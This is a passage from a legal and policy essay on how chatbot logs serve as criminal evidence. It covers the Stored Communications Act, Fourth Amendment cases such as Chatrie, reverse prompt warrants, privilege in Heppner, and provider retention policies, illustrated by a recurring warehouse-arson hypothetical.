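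Flags and reviewers' notes are the company's own records about an account, but a note that quotes a message also reveals that message's content, so these records do not fit neatly into any row.

It is unsettled whether the act covers chatbots. Its definition of an electronic communication includes any transfer of writing or data by wire or similar means, and does not mention a human at each end. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and answers clearly qualify, because for more than 20 years courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications. She also cites the surveillance lawyers Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who say the act's legislative history supports covering prompts "even if there is no second party".

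It is less clear whether a chatbot company is either of the two kinds of business the act covers. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a federal court held that Amazon did not become an electronic communication service merely by receiving messages from its customers. A chatbot company also receives messages meant for its own system. It looks more like a remote computing service, since it processes text for the user. But the act protects content held by such a service only if the company is not allowed to access it to provide other services. Many providers are allowed to use chats to train their models, so a user who has turned off training might have more protection than one who has not.

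Federal agents have cited the act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession that the act applies, though she admits that the wording may come from a template. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI failed to persuade Judge Corley that the act covered ChatGPT.

If the act does not apply, only the Constitution prevents the police from demanding chats with a subpoena, and companies are freer to volunteer them. If it does apply, private litigants generally cannot get a user's messages from the provider, even with a subpoena. The provider would also need an exception for each referral. The emergency exception applies only if the provider believes in good faith that the danger requires disclosure without delay, which may be one reason OpenAI's published threshold mentions an "imminent" risk. A company that reported chats about an attack months away might have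 to argue that the user had consented by accepting its privacy policy.

### How often governments ask

Government requests to OpenAI rose about elevenfold in 18 months. OpenAI counted 71 in the second half of 2024, and its latest figures add up to 794 for the first half of 2026.

| Requests to OpenAI | Account data | Content of chats | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
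| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content and 146 of the 224 requests for account data. Anthropic received no requests in the first half of that year. In the second half, it received two requests for content and provided data for both, and it received 20 requests for account data and provided data for seven. It also received seven requests to preserve data, which the police can use to stop a company from deleting a log while they seek a warrant.

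These numbers are very small for services with so many users, but they leave out chats that police found on people's devices. They also leave out national security demands, which American companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249.

OpenAI's referrals may now bring more chats to police attention than government requests do. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 and received 146 content requests in the previous six months. The comparison is rough because one request can cover several accounts.

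### From bank slips to chat logs

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for a search to be reasonable. But under the third-party doctrine, the government does not search a person when it obtains information the person voluntarily gave to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a bank's copies of checks and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to the phone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Taken literally, the doctrine would cover every conversation with a commercial chatbot.

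The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Without a warrant, police had obtained records of the cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining a week or more of these records was a search. It reasoned that the records reveal a great deal about a person's life and that people do not really choose to share them, since using a phone creates them.

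The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police investigating an armed robbery at a Virginia credit union had served Google with a geofence warrant, which demands location data for every phone near a place at a particular time. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then further data on nine of them, then the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining even two hours of location data was a search. It left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

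Much of Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion in *Chatrie* fits chatbot conversations, although the case did not concern them. She compared the location records to a "personal journal", and to emails and documents that users regard as their own even though Google stores them. She refused to decide privacy app by app, and wrote that people do not give it up "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026), two lawyers argue that this reasoning, combined with *Warshak*, should protect chats. They point out that a prompt can reveal a person's motives and state of mind, which a few search terms rarely do.

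The main argument against protection is that a user types each prompt on purpose, whereas a phone records its location automatically. The company also has to process each prompt to answer it, so it is more like the recipient of a letter than the post office that carries it, and a recipient may show a letter to the police. It might not help the user that a machine receives the prompt, because in *Smith v. Maryland* the Court refused to treat automatic telephone equipment differently from a human operator.

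Justice Samuel Alito made a related argument in his *Chatrie* dissent, writing that Google was not a neutral custodian of the location data because it used the data for its own business, including advertising. Some state courts still apply the third-party doctrine broadly. According to Fallon, a lawyer who writes about data privacy, Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

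*Chatrie* strengthens the argument for protecting chats. People write chats on purpose, but they also write emails and calendar entries on purpose, and the majority used both as examples of private material. The argument is weaker for flags and reviewers' notes because the user does not write them and cannot edit them, so they are closer to the bank's records in *Miller*.

Even if a defendant wins this argument, the court may still admit the evidence under the good-faith exception, which applies when officers reasonably relied on a warrant later found invalid. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the location data anyway. The constitutional rule would matter most if police obtained chats without any warrant, because a breach of the Stored Communications Act alone does not normally keep evidence out of court.

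### Finding a user from his prompts

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data came in *United States v. Hoehner*, a Maine case named in Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). Agents wanted to identify the administrator of child abuse sites on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some of the exchanges. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

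Agents used that harmless question to help describe an account whose owner they could not name. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant specified the prompt, its approximate date in April 2025, and ChatGPT's responses. It required OpenAI to provide the user's name, login details, IP addresses and session history for that month. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) adds that the government sought the user's other conversations and payment data. OpenAI produced an Excel spreadsheet, but its contents were not public when Pfefferkorn wrote.

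She considers this warrant properly limited because only one account was likely to contain that prompt and those long answers, and agents already had evidence connecting the person who typed the prompt to the sites. She is more worried about "reverse prompt warrants", which would require a company to identify everyone who had typed a particular question, without reason to suspect each of them.

Police have already used this method with search engines. After a house fire in Denver killed five people, officers used a warrant to ask Google who had searched for the address in the preceding 15 days. The results led them to a group of teenagers. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's supreme court recognized a privacy interest in search history under the state constitution and said that courts must examine such warrants with particular care because searching for information is a form of expression.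 It still allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith.

Suppose the police have no suspect for the warehouse fire and ask the provider which users mentioned the building's address in the previous month. The list might include the man, his former partner, an insurance agent and a delivery driver. If they instead ask which users asked how investigators recognize arson, they might get 5,000 names, mostly students, novelists and people who watch crime dramas. Even if the arsonist is among them, the average person on the list has a 0.02% chance of being him.

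A reverse warrant exposes innocent people before the police receive any names, because the company must search everybody's records to find matches. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals court held for this reason that geofence warrants are general warrants, the open-ended searches that the Fourth Amendment forbids. The police may then learn private details about the people whose records match. In *Chatrie*, the records of three of the nine users showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Justice Jackson noted that officers had first sought further data on all 19 users and narrowed their request only because Google insisted.

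Prompts also make the matching less precise. People can ask a chatbot the same thing in many ways, so a search for exact words would miss many relevant prompts. A search by meaning would find more, but the software's similarity ratings would then determine who became a suspect.

Google's experience suggests that requests for chat logs could increase quickly. It received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In 2025 it moved the location records onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Google also fought a 2023 demand to identify hundreds of people who had searched for the two main parties' headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there. It called the demand "grossly overbroad", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026). OpenAI could object to such demands on similar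 grounds, since its policy has required requests to identify the account unambiguously.

### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a provider that scans chats on its own initiative can find evidence without a warrant. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the police may repeat a private search but not go beyond it. In that case, federal agents looked inside a damaged parcel after FedEx employees had opened it and found white powder.

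*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how the police can lose this advantage. AOL's filter matched one image attached to an email with a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, the clearinghouse for such reports, where an analyst opened the message and all four attachments. A federal appeals court did not fault AOL's own scan, but held that NCMEC was part of the government, or at least its agent, and had searched more than AOL had. Courts later admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception.

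A private company can also become the government's agent if the government requires or encourages it to search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railroads to give workers some drug tests and allowed them to give others. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the rules removed legal obstacles to them and the government wanted the results. The Court upheld the tests because they served railroad safety, but that justification would be harder to extend to an ordinary search for evidence of crime.

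A law that required providers to scan every chat for violent plans would probably turn each scan into a government search, done without a warrant or any suspicion of the user. A defendant could ask the court to exclude the flagged chat and any evidence it led to. The law might therefore uncover more plans but make it harder to convict the people who made them.

A duty to report does not create the same problem if the company decides for itself whether to search. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), an appeals court held that AOL did not become a government agent merely because it had to report the abuse images it found. Prosecutors therefore benefit from the provision in § 2258A that providers do not have to monitor their users.

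It can also matter whether an employee opened the file. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had flagged four images as matches, but nobody at Google had looked at them before an officer opened them without a warrant. The appeals court ruled the evidence inadmissible. Other appeals courts have allowed such evidence because a match between digital fingerprints is nearly certain to be right. That reasoning does not apply to a classifier's guess that a chat is about violence.

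In the warehouse example, the police could probably read whatever the reviewer had read and sent them. But nobody had opened the flagged chats from the second account, so officers who received them would be wise to get a warrant before reading them.

### Chats about a legal defense

Prosecutors may not use confidential communications between a suspect and his lawyer, even if they have a valid warrant. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff considered whether this protection covers chats with an AI model. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had learned that he was under investigation. He used Claude to write reports on possible defenses, which his lawyers had not requested, and later gave them the reports. FBI agents seized about 31 documents containing the exchanges when they searched his home.

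Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer, which was sufficient on its own. He added that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. He also found that Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, which responds that it cannot give any. Heppner later sent the documents to his lawyers, but that did not make them privileged.

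The ruling on confidentiality is the most doubtful. Email providers can also disclose messages in some circumstances, but clients do not lose privilege by writing to their lawyers through Gmail. Four months after the ruling, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that people can keep a privacy interest in data they store with a company, although courts apply a different test for privilege.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit or trial. Rakoff said the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that if they had, Claude might have counted as their agent for purposes of privilege, as an accountant sometimes does.

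Other judges have protected AI-assisted legal work in civil cases. The judge in *Warner v. Gilbarco* did so a week before Rakoff's written opinion, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*. In June 2026, Justice Rhonda Fischer, a New York state judge, blocked a subpoena for a person's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and work product (The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026)). Part of the difference is that the federal rules for civil cases expressly protect material that a party prepares himself. But judges also disagree about the principle, since Rakoff rejected an earlier ruling from his own court that material can be work product even if no lawyer directed its preparation.

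A third approach is to let the government obtain the chats and deal with privilege afterward. A securities-fraud defendant named Kim argued that a warrant for his ChatGPT records would expose his discussions with his lawyer, and Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI to wait while she considered his argument (Inner City Press (2026)). She then refused to block the warrant but left him free to claim privilege over particular items, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski. This approach avoids ruling on chats the judge has not seen, but prosecutors might see the defendant's strategy before he can claim privilege.

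Sam Altman has proposed a broader "AI privilege", which would treat talking to a chatbot somewhat like talking to a doctor or lawyer. Supporters could cite *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy because patients need confidentiality to speak openly. Many people tell chatbots the kinds of things patients tell therapists. The law professor Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, objects that existing privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and, unlike a chatbot, can face discipline.

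Providers would also have an interest in such a privilege, because it might keep damaging chats from people who sue them. A legislature could limit it to users seeking medical or legal help and let courts override it when a victim needs the evidence.

Even a broad AI privilege would probably not cover the messages the man in the warehouse example sent while planning the fire. A client who consults a lawyer to further a crime loses attorney-client privilege, and lawmakers would have little reason to give a chatbot's user more protection. He would have a better claim to privilege if he asked the chatbot how to defend himself after his arrest.

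## How long to keep logs

A warrant for a chat log is useful only if the provider still has the log. In the warehouse example, suppose the man asks his three questions on days 1, 8 and 15, and says on day 15 that he is writing a novel. The reviewer closes his account on day 21, and he opens the second one the next day. The warehouse burns on day 28. The police do not suspect him until day 70, when they serve a warrant on the provider. Which logs they get depends on the provider's retention period, the time it keeps a log before deleting it.

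### What old logs are good for

Criminal cases often need old chats. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account eight months before the attack. If it had deleted the whole log after 30 days, there would be no record of what she wrote on that account, and the families would have to rely on employees' memories to prove what the company knew.

Old records can also clear people. In 2009, New York police arrested Rodney Bradford for a robbery. Facebook's records showed that someone had updated his page from his father's apartment in Harlem about a minute before the crime, and prosecutors dropped the case. Somebody else could have typed the update, but witnesses also said he was there. A long chatbot conversation about homework could help an arson suspect in the same way if it took place when the fire started, and it would be harder for a friend to fake than a Facebook update.

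A provider also needs some records to recognize a banned user who returns, but these don't have to include the user's messages. It can keep a digest, a short code calculated from data such as a card or phone number. The same number always produces the same code, so the provider can spot a match without storing the number itself. A digest can still reveal a phone number, because a computer can quickly calculate the code for every possible number and find the one that matches. The provider can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, as long as nobody steals the key.

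### The costs of keeping them

Anything a company stores can leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats.

Employees can misuse records too, sometimes for a government. In 2022, a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of secretly acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said a colleague, who had left the country, had looked up more than 6,000 accounts, including those of Saudi dissidents. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't post, so chat logs would be more useful to such a government than Twitter data.

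A court can also force the disclosure of chat logs, even when the user isn't suspected of anything. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a teenager, R.K.C., who sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health. At 14, he had asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The companies' lawyers put this and other intimate chats into the public court record. R.K.C.'s lawyers say the chats did not affect the outcome of the case.

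Self-censorship is harder to measure, because nobody can count the questions that people decide not to ask. The best evidence predates chatbots and concerns what people did online after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after the revelations. For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had people rate 282 search terms for sensitivity. After June 2013, Google users searched less for terms that raters thought might get a user into trouble with the US government.

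These studies show that people avoid lawful reading when they think the government is watching, but not how much the retention period matters. A user who fears a police visit may be as nervous about a company that keeps chats for 30 days as about one that keeps them for two years. Shorter retention probably does more to limit leaks and lawsuits than to reassure users, many of whom don't know how long their chats are kept.

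### What the companies keep

ChatGPT saves ordinary chats until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Google deletes ordinary Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period.

| Kind of chat | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Until the user deletes it | No fixed limit; the user can delete it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
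| Deleted by the user | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that a reviewer has read stay for up to three years |
| Flagged | Longer if security requires it | Up to two years; safety scores up to seven | Longer if security requires it |
| Business use through an API | Up to 30 days by default | 30 days for the most capable models | Separate terms |
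| Zero data retention | Nothing, except suspected child abuse images and in some high-risk cases | Nothing, unless the chat is flagged | Separate terms |

Temporary chats do not appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety, and Google keeps them for 72 hours.

Deleting a chat does not delete copies that the company has already separated from the user's account. Anthropic may keep such copies in its training systems for up to five years if the user has allowed training. The copies carry some privacy risk, since people often name themselves in their messages, but they are poor evidence against anyone because the company has removed the link to the user. The same is true of the Gemini chats that Google's outside reviewers read.

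Zero data retention also has exceptions. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may still keep a flagged chat for up to two years. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for a specific customer and model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, and can then keep flagged content and have people read it. The notice could tip off a business that is itself the wrongdoer, but not an employee or customer misusing the business's account.

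Anthropic tried to end zero retention for its most capable models in June 2026. It explained that some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. A user may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping the model will answer one, and a filter that keeps no record of earlier versions cannot detect the pattern. The man in the warehouse example poses the same problem more slowly, because his first question looks harmless until he asks the third.

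Many businesses refused to accept the change. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms could not use the models under their own privacy rules, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them. Within three months, Anthropic announced that customers could instead keep the logs in their own cloud storage. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company's software will analyze recent traffic and send any flags directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

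This changes who would know about a planned crime as well as who holds the data. If an employee of a trucking company used such a system to plan an attack on a rival's depot, the company's security team would get the flag, and a court asking who knew about the plan would look there first. But the software might not flag the plan, since Anthropic's examples of what it looks for are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen passwords.

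### The New York Times and the deleted chats

A court can override all these periods. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train ChatGPT, and other publishers later joined the litigation. The plaintiffs wanted the chatbot's output logs to see how often it reproduced their work.

In January 2025, the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting chats that might be evidence. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to make the company keep everything but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. Four months later, OpenAI had still not said whether it would. On May 13, her *Order* (Wang, 2025) required the company to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

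OpenAI (2025) protested the next day that the order made it disregard its commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang refused to reconsider, but said at a hearing that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public. In June, the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they have been infringing copyright.

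If that is right, the chats that users keep are a biased sample, and an expert who studied only those would underestimate how much copying occurs. But we can infer almost nothing about any one user from a deletion, because people also delete chats about illnesses, divorces and surprise parties. A prosecutor who asked jurors to infer guilt from a deleted chat would therefore need evidence of why the defendant deleted it.

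The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or customers with zero data retention, whose data OpenAI did not store (OpenAI, *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, 2025). The order was in force in June 2025, when OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account. If that was a consumer account, OpenAI would have had to keep her chats even if she had deleted them.

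OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and had to continue preserving data from certain listed accounts. In October, OpenAI said that it was still storing some data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could access it, to meet legal obligations. Those obligations can include police warrants, so data kept because of a copyright suit may provide evidence of unrelated crimes.

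OpenAI and the publishers then disputed how many chats the publishers could see. OpenAI offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang instead ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026, rejecting the company's argument about users' privacy (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million chats from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

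Removing names protects users in a copyright case with little loss of evidence, because publishers can measure how often ChatGPT copies articles without knowing who was asking. It would make the log nearly useless in the warehouse case, where a prosecutor needs one person's chats with his name attached. Most of the 108 million chats belong to people who have nothing to do with the copyright dispute, and some will contain details that identify them even after the names are removed.

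In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI by barring it from relying on the sample of 20 million chats and telling jurors that the full logs would have shown substantial copying. They allege that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and kept deleting some after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). These are one side's claims. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

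### Rules that pull each way

The storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, so each provider has to choose one and justify it. A provider could probably justify keeping a flagged threat for a year or two to recognize the user if he returned, but would struggle to justify keeping everyone's chats forever in case the police asked for some of them.

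Users can also demand deletion under Article 17, but a company may refuse if it needs the data for legal claims. An American court order does not fit easily into these rules, because a legal obligation justifies keeping data under the GDPR only if it comes from EU or member-state law. That helps explain why the October agreement left out European requests. Before then, OpenAI had faced an order for more than four months that might have required it to keep data in violation of European law.

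A European legislature would have trouble requiring providers to keep every chat. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's highest court struck down a directive under which phone and internet companies had to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. Those records showed who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. A law covering the full text of chats would interfere with privacy much more.

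The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to record events automatically. The companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. The logs are meant for tracing malfunctions and monitoring the system, so they need not contain whole conversations. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could use it to plan arson.

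These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for most stand-alone systems, and from August 2, 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028. China's Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

American law has no general limit on how long a provider can keep chats, and usually no minimum either. The main federal rule requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A judge in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment case about missing emails, explained that a company must then suspend routine deletion and put a "litigation hold" on relevant documents.

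### When deletion becomes destruction of evidence

A deletion schedule is lawful in itself, as the Supreme Court said in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). Andersen was the accounting firm for Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. As regulators began to investigate Enron, Andersen managers reminded staff to follow the firm's document policy, and the staff shredded large amounts of paper. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, but the Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions did not require proof that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The Court noted that businesses commonly have document policies, in part to keep information from others, including the government.

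Congress had already passed a broader law in response to the scandal. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, anyone who knowingly destroys a record with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not begun. A user who deletes his chats because he expects a federal arson investigation could also commit this crime, whether or not he set the fire.

In a civil suit, the penalty for losing evidence depends on why it was lost. Rule 37(e) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* covers electronic information that a party should have preserved but lost because it did not take reasonable steps. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting jurors hear about the loss. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, not just that it was grossly careless, before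 telling jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavorable or deciding the case against the party.

In the warehouse example, the provider probably has no duty to preserve anything when it bans the man on day 21, because a ban for suspicious questions rarely leads to a lawsuit. Suppose it deletes chats after 30 days, and the guard's family writes on day 40 to say that they may sue. By then, the provider has lawfully deleted the first two questions, but it must stop the third from being deleted on day 45. If an engineer forgets to change the setting, the judge can order steps to repair the harm to the family's case. If a manager tells the engineer to leave the setting alone, the judge may tell jurors to assume that the missing chat would have hurt the provider's case.

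An innocent suspect has much less protection against deletion. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that police who fail to keep potentially useful evidence do not violate the Constitution unless they acted in bad faith. That rule applies to the government. A provider that is not part of the case usually has no duty to keep chats for a suspect until it receives a court order or subpoena. The chats that would have helped him may be gone before he has a lawyer who thinks to ask for them.

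### Five policies for the warehouse

The following table shows the results of five possible policies in the man's case, assuming that each policy covers the whole log, including flags and reviewers' notes, and that nobody asks the provider to preserve anything before day 70.

| Policy | What the police would find on day 70 | Who bears the risk | What the provider could deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Both accounts in full, with flags and notes | Every user, indefinitely | Having read the chats that nobody opened |
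| Delete after 30 days | Nothing | Every user for a month; victims and wrongly accused users after that | Nearly everything, unless the reviewer remembers |
| Keep flagged chats longer | The flagged questions and the reviewer's notes, but none of his other chats | Flagged users, most of them innocent | Knowing about plans its filter missed |
| Keep only flags and digests | Dates, categories, scores and a matching payment card, but no messages | Flagged users, who cannot show what they wrote | Knowing what the messages said |
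| Keep nothing | Nothing | Victims, and innocent users whose chats would have cleared them | Nearly everything |

Keeping every chat log is a bad policy, even though it gives the best evidence in this case. It would expose hundreds of millions of people to preserve the chats of a few. It would also increase the provider's legal burden, since divorce lawyers and copyright plaintiffs would know there were chats to request.

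Deleting logs after 30 days works well if the police are quick. On day 30 they could have obtained every message by asking the provider to preserve the log while they sought a warrant, but by day 58 they would find nothing. The policy therefore works better for kidnappings and threats, where investigators usually know whom to look for within days, than for arson or fraud. It also deletes the reviewer's notes, so the written proof of a company's terrible decision would disappear after a month. The reviewer could still testify, but jurors tend to trust a note written on day 21 more than a memory two years later.

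A provider that keeps only flags and digests can prove that its software flagged something alarming and that someone returned with the same payment card. This would help the family show that the provider had been warned. It would help much less in the man's trial, because the flag "violence, high severity" could describe either a plan to burn a warehouse or a chapter about one. A digest of each message would let the police confirm that a copy from another source was genuine, but changing a single letter produces a completely different digest, so the police couldn't use it to verify a paraphrase or an inaccurate transcription.

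If the provider stores no chats, the man's phone may hold none either, because chat apps normally load a user's history from the provider's computers. The reviewer would also have had no chats to read, and the man would probably have kept his first account. The provider could truthfully say that it knew nothing, so a rule that bases liability on knowledge gives providers an incentive not to keep logs.

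Keeping flagged chats longer is the best of the five options. It preserves the messages most likely to matter, and the provider cannot easily deny what its staff read. But the resulting record can mislead a jury.

### The context that disappears

If a company keeps only the chats that a filter flags for violence, it will keep the question about arson investigators and delete the chapter outlines. If the man really was a novelist, the chats that proved it might be routinely deleted because the filter didn't flag them. The rule of completeness would not help him at trial, because prosecutors cannot introduce the rest of a conversation that has been deleted.

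Keeping only the flagged chats can make it much harder to tell guilty people from innocent ones. In the earlier example with 1,000 suspects, six guilty people and about 20 innocent ones asked how investigators recognize arson, so each had a 23% chance of being guilty. Suppose half of the innocent people had other chats that explained the question, such as coursework or a draft, and none of the guilty did. With complete logs, the police could rule out those ten, and the chance for each of the others would rise to about 38%. With only the flagged chats, the police could rule out no one, and all 26 people would remain equally suspect.

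Deleting messages by age can also distort a log. If messages were deleted after 30 days and the police arrived on day 40, they would find only the third question, with the refusal and the claim about a novel. Any earlier mention of the novel, which would have supported his story, would be gone. The deletion would help him if he was guilty, because his question about when the warehouse was empty would also be gone.

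Keeping only flagged chats also makes the provider look better, because its records leave out any dangerous conversations its filter missed, and neither a regulator nor a plaintiff can count them. To test the filter, a provider could keep a small random sample of unflagged chats, without names.

For individual cases, the provider could keep a user's whole recent history, but only after a reviewer confirms that a flag is serious. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users, the filter flagged about a million people, but only 10,900 remained after human review. Keeping everything those 10,900 wrote in the previous month would intrude more on each of them, but it would expose far fewer people than keeping the flagged chats of all one million. The provider could seal these histories, log every time someone opened one, and delete them after two years unless a case was under way.

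Under that policy, the reviewer's decision on day 21 would have saved everything the man had written since day 1, including any mention of a novel. Nobody opened the second account's flagged chats, so they would still be deleted by day 58 unless the provider also kept chats from accounts that used a banned user's payment card.
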